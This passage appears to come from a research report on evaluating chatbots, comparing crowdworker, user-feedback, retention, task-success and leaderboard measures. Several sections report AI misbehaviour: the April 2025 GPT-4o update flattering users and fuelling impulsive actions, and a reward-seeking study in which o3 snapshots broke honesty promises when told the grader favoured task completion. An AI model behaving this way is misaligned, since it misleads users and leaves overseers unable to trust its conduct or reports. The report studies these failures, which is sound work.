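When LaMDA played Mount Everest, 35% of its replies were unhelpful, mostly because of unsupported facts. About 30% of its replies contained claims that crowdworkers could not trace to a known source. The music recommender's failures are harder to explain. 43% of its replies were unhelpful, but only about 9% failed to recommend any music and about 7% gave a broken link, so at least 27% had some other problem. Perhaps many of the suggestions didn't fit the request.

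Thoppilan and colleagues define a helpful reply as one that "the user" finds useful and correct, but the labels came from people who had only read the conversation. Someone reading the conversation can check that a song exists and matches a request for something soothing, but can't know whether the user liked it.

### Participants and onlookers

Numaya and colleagues found that onlookers' preference ratings correlated with participants' at only 0.14 for emotional conversations and 0.35 for factual ones. Some of this disagreement between onlookers and participants may be noise, since the three onlookers also agreed little with one another (alpha was below 0.25). With an alpha of 0.25, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the onlookers' average rating a reliability of 0.50. The correlation could then reach √0.50, or 0.71, if participants' own ratings were perfectly reliable. Even with an alpha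 of 0.10, the limit would be 0.50. Noise therefore probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, although with about 50 emotional conversations, the figure of 0.14 is uncertain by almost 0.3 either way.

Other answers in the same study suggest that participants and onlookers noticed different things. Participants rated how similar the chatbot's way of speaking was to their own, and these ratings correlated with how much they liked the conversation, at 0.75 for emotional topics and 0.67 for factual ones. Both ratings came from the same person, so a halo effect may have raised these correlations. When onlookers rated the same similarity, their ratings correlated with the participants' similarity ratings at −0.28 and 0.01, respectively.

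In one conversation, a participant wrote rather formally about preparing their taxes, and the chatbot's replies were full of "Ah" and "huh". The participant rated the similarity of their styles 2, while the onlookers' ratings averaged 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the participant remembered having to adapt to the chatbot, while the onlookers noticed that the two ended up sounding alike.

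Participants who found a chatbot inconsistent also disliked the conversation, but those who found it consistent gave preference ratings across the whole range. Consistency seems to be a minimum requirement, which would explain why it predicts preference poorly once nearly every chatbot meets it. In the factual conversations, onlookers' consistency ratings correlated with participants' preferences at 0.47, slightly more strongly than the onlookers' guesses about preference did. Asking onlookers what happened may work better than asking them how someone else felt, but the evidence is thin, because in the emotional conversations the same correlation was only 0.17.

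*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford study, compared the two views on practical tasks using four language models. TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage were versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Davinci, also a GPT-3 model, and Jumbo, from AI21 Labs, had no such training.

In one task, 39 crowdworkers corrected summaries of news articles, ten per session, and then rated how helpful the model had been. Eighteen other crowdworkers judged the original summaries of 100 articles without having worked with the model.

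| Model | Participants: helpfulness, 1 to 5 | Size of edits, in words | Onlookers: consistent with the article | Onlookers: relevance, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 4.20 | 12.4 | 65% | 4.07 |
| TextBabbage | 3.40 | 16.3 | 89% | 4.15 |
| Davinci | 3.80 | 14.2 | 57% | 3.70 |
| Jumbo | 3.30 | 15.1 | 56% | 3.80 |

Onlookers rated TextBabbage's summaries the most consistent by a wide margin, but participants had to change them the most. TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles than the other models did. Copied text rarely contradicts its source, so it does well on consistency, but it may still need a lot of rewriting to become a good summary.

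Participants could also see whether a model learned their preferences during the session, which onlookers couldn't. The system added each corrected summary to the examples it gave the model. Over the session, participants' corrections got smaller with TextDavinci and larger with TextBabbage. The difference in edit size between the two models was statistically significant, but the difference in helpfulness ratings was not.

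An outside rater may also not know what the user needed. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer for a user. A language model plays the user and rates the outcome from 1 to 5 against a full description of what that user wants. Two people also rated 990 outcomes based on the conversation, the final answer and the web pages open at the end, without seeing the original task. Each matched the simulated user's rating only about 37% of the time. The simulated user's ratings separated successes from failures better than theirs did, probably because the simulated user knew the goal. But its ratings can't show how satisfied a real person would have been.

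The same gap exists when researchers ask about satisfaction directly. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Prolific workers chose which of two systems the user would find more satisfying. They were told to consider helpfulness, tone, responsiveness, clarity and fit to the user's style, but to ignore whether the task succeeded. A user who asked for a hotel booking and didn't get one would probably take that into account. Even on this narrower question, agreement between two workers was modest, with a kappa of 0.30 when neither chose a tie. LLM judges agreed with the workers 76% of the time, while the workers agreed with each other 65% of the time. None of these figures measures agreement with real users.

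Some researchers therefore start from users' own reports. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) looks for signs of dissatisfaction in what users write back to a chatbot. It uses labels from those users because earlier studies often found that observers misjudged people's emotions. This method doesn't require a questionnaire after every reply, but it misses users who give up without writing back.

### Thumbs up, thumbs down

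Developers with a public product can collect reactions from real users at almost no cost. ChatGPT, for example, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this feedback as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Approval rates from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can be misleading because users choose whether to click. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the developer receives 9 positive votes and 10 negative ones. The approval rate is 47%, although 90% of the replies satisfied the user. If a new button design makes only satisfied users twice as likely to click, approval rises to 64% without any change in the chatbot.

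Comparing two versions of a chatbot at the same time, with users assigned at random, removes much of this problem as long as the version doesn't affect who clicks. It doesn't remove mistakes that users share. Users may well click thumbs-up when they believe a false answer or when the chatbot praises their bad plan.

### Return visits

Retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, measures what people do rather than what they say. It also covers a longer period than a single reply, so a chatbot that people enjoy at first but find tedious after a week should lose users.

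People return to a chatbot for different reasons. One person comes back because it solved a problem, another because it didn't and they have to try again, and a third because they feel unable to make decisions without it. Someone whose only question got a perfect answer may never return. Price, habit and a lack of alternatives also affect whether people return.

The number of messages is just as ambiguous. The Stanford researchers treated fewer messages as a sign of efficiency in a quiz, but more messages as a sign of engagement in a crossword task. In the quiz, people who consulted TextDavinci sent it 1.8 messages per question, compared with 2.7 for Davinci, and got more answers right. In the crossword task, some of the most persistent participants were rewording their questions in the hope of a more helpful answer.

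Thoppilan and colleagues distinguish interestingness from the ability to draw people into further conversation. They also warn that people can come to depend on a chatbot, a harm that could be mistaken for success in retention figures.

Researchers can ask people whether they want to talk to a chatbot again instead of waiting to see if they do. Lee and colleagues at Stanford had 189 crowdworkers talk with the four models about everyday social situations. They then marked replies using questions based on LaMDA's, and answered on a scale of 1 to 5 whether they would want to talk to the chatbot again. The average in the table was calculated for this report.

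| Model | Sensibleness | Specificity | Average of the two | Would talk again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 94% | 83% | 88.5% | 4.09 |
| Davinci | 89% | 92% | 90.5% | 3.80 |
| TextBabbage | 84% | 81% | 82.5% | 3.35 |
| Jumbo | 86% | 84% | 85.0% | 3.21 |

The average puts the same two models on top as willingness to talk again, but it reverses the order within both the top pair and the bottom pair. Neither reversal means much, because the differences in willingness within each pair were not statistically significant. The average also differs slightly from SSA, since participants could mark a reply as specific even if it made no sense. The result still gives some support to Meena's two questions, because in this test they separated the top two chatbots from the bottom two.

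Participants also marked replies that made them not want to talk to the chatbot again. They left 91% of replies unmarked for both TextDavinci and Davinci, although TextDavinci scored higher on fluency, sensibleness and interestingness. The researchers suggest that Davinci made up for its faults by being more specific, but four models are too few to test this. People may also say they would talk to a chatbot again and then not do it.

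### Task success

Counting completed tasks doesn't rely on opinions, and the results can differ from ratings. In the Stanford crossword task, about 350 crowdworkers each spent half an hour on one of five puzzles with help from one of the models. They rated TextDavinci clearly the most helpful, at 3.14 out of 5 compared with 1.92 to 2.27 for the others. Yet people who used it filled in significantly more letters correctly on only one of the five puzzles, and they did worse on another.

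TextBabbage's users had the lowest accuracy of the four groups, with 47% of letters correct, but they enjoyed working with their model more than the Davinci and Jumbo groups did. When one participant asked who had won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage named the United States. The researchers suspect that users found fluent, confident errors like this one helpful.

A success rate depends on both the person and the chatbot. To separate their contributions, the quiz had participants answer half the questions alone and half with a model. People who had TextDavinci did better than people without help in all five subjects. But testing the models by themselves would not have predicted how well they worked as assistants in two of the subjects. On American foreign policy, TextDavinci and Davinci were more accurate by themselves than when people used them as assistants. On nutrition, TextBabbage was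 the worst model by itself but tied for the best as an assistant.

Many conversations have no task to complete. When someone wants company, or wants to think aloud about a difficult decision, there is no correct answer to score the chatbot's replies against. A crossword does have correct answers, but it is also partly entertainment, and one participant remarked that the puzzle might be less fun if the AI gave all of them.

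### Public voting sites

On Arena and similar sites, people vote on replies to their own requests, so developers don't choose the questions. But visitors choose to take part, often to try out models, and they usually vote before they have used the answer, for example before taking the trip they asked for advice about.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, argued that Arena's ranking also favored a few large companies. Developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. In an experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test made of similar requests. Some of the researchers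 worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Suppose a developer privately tests 27 versions that are all equally good, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 rating points. The highest-scoring version will, on average, look about 20 points better than it is. On Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons, which is small but can move a model several places among close rivals.

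Arena's operators disputed several of the paper's figures. They also replied that every developer was free to submit models for testing, and that it isn't unfair for one to submit more than another. This answers the complaint about unequal rules better than the complaint about selection. New votes after release can correct a lucky score. But if the versions really differ, the developer has picked the one Arena's voters like best, and new votes will confirm the choice. Whether that is a fault depends on how closely those voters resemble the people who will use the model.

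Voting sites remain influential in 2026. Many now offer style control, but it doesn't address private testing or unequal access to data, and it doesn't help voters recognize when a persuasive answer is wrong.

### Ratings as a training target

When developers use ratings to train a chatbot or choose its replies, and not just to evaluate it, any difference between what raters reward and what users need affects what the chatbot says.

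LaMDA's developers used the model to predict ratings for 2.5 million lines of dialogue from the original training data, then trained it further on the 800,000 lines it predicted to be safe, sensible, specific and interesting. In conversation, LaMDA also used predicted ratings to rank possible replies, using the formula described earlier, which gives sensibleness triple weight.

Suppose LaMDA is choosing between two candidate replies. A cautious one has probabilities of 0.95 for being sensible, 0.5 for specific and 0.1 for interesting, so it scores 3 × 0.95 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.45. A livelier reply with a plausible but invented detail has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, so it scores 4.2 and is chosen. A separate step, which searched for sources and rewrote unsupported claims, had to deal with such cases.

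Preference training works on the same principle but changes the chatbot itself. The preference model gives each reply a score r, so that

probability that raters choose A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model from earlier, with each strength written as exp(r). Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores while staying fairly close to its original behavior. In the idealized form of this training, each reply's new probability is proportional to

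old probability × exp(r / β)

where a smaller β lets the chatbot move further from where it began.

Training on ratings can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. If raters choose a flattering reply over a plain one 55% of the time, its score is 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by exp(2), or about 7.4. A chatbot that used to give the two replies equally often would now flatter 88% of the time. Nobody would have asked for this much flattery, but raters who saw one pair at a time would have had no reason to object.

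### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this happened to ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to the model behind it, GPT-4o. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

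Changing the weights on two signals can change which reply scores higher overall, even if the replies and their ratings stay the same. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 90% of the weight on the main signal and 10% on user approval, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.68.

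OpenAI's standard tests of the update gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and the users' response, and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

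OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, reproduces this passage. A reply that feels supportive today may be bad for someone who asks for advice every evening, and OpenAI said that far more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before.

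OpenAI's account is limited evidence against thumbs votes. The company called it an early assessment, the update combined several changes, and OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the votes. It also reported that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse. But the failure of the user trial is hard to dismiss, because users approved of the same version that OpenAI withdrew days later.

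OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behavior problems block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to the judgment of people who test a model by talking to it.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A chatbot might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Their graders are automated programs that score a model's work during training, mostly on coding tasks.

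Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that aims to please the grader then behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developers want. To separate the two aims, the researchers wrote two opposite versions of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained a copy of the same model on each version. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the reverse was true. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

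The models were snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. Later snapshots also followed the grader's preferences more on harmless matters of coding style, on average across 14 tests. The same method also detected a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Switching the grader's supposed preference changed that model's behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

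None of this shows that chatbots tailor their behavior to please crowdworkers. The researchers limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, although they suggest that a model trained on human preferences might be most attentive to rewards in conversation. The difficulty they describe would also arise there, since a chatbot that is kind because raters reward kindness will be rated as highly as one that is kind for better reasons. The two may behave differently when nobody is rating them, or when raters can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

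### What crowdworkers can catch that users miss

The faults of user feedback are also the best argument for paying people to rate. A team that hires crowdworkers decides what they see, so it can give every version of a chatbot the same requests, whereas users' requests change with the news and the school year. It can also test rare cases. If one conversation in 10,000 involves someone in serious danger and 1% of users click a rating button, a million conversations will produce about one rating of how the chatbot handled such a case. Crowdworkers can judge several hundred such cases before the chatbot is released.

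Results under such controlled conditions are easier to repeat, as Meena's seven evaluations showed. With live users, nobody can recreate last April's conditions to check whether a rise in approval was real.

Paid raters can also look for harms that satisfied users don't report. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot playing Mount Everest has little reason to check its facts, but crowdworkers with a search tool found unsupported facts in almost a third of its replies. Raters may also notice more easily than the user that a chatbot has praised a reckless plan, because they aren't the ones being flattered. LaMDA's safety raters judged replies against written rules, whether or not the person in the conversation had minded.

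Controlled testing works only if someone asks the right question. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update were controlled and repeatable, but they missed the sycophancy because none of them measured it. Raters who are asked only to choose the reply they prefer may reward flattery just as users do.

Labels on single replies also miss harms that build up slowly. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their safety labels don't capture delayed effects such as growing dependence on the chatbot. Each reply in a year of conversations could pass every safety rule while the user gradually stops talking to friends. Researchers would have to follow the same users for months to detect this, and ask about the rest of their lives as well as the chatbot.
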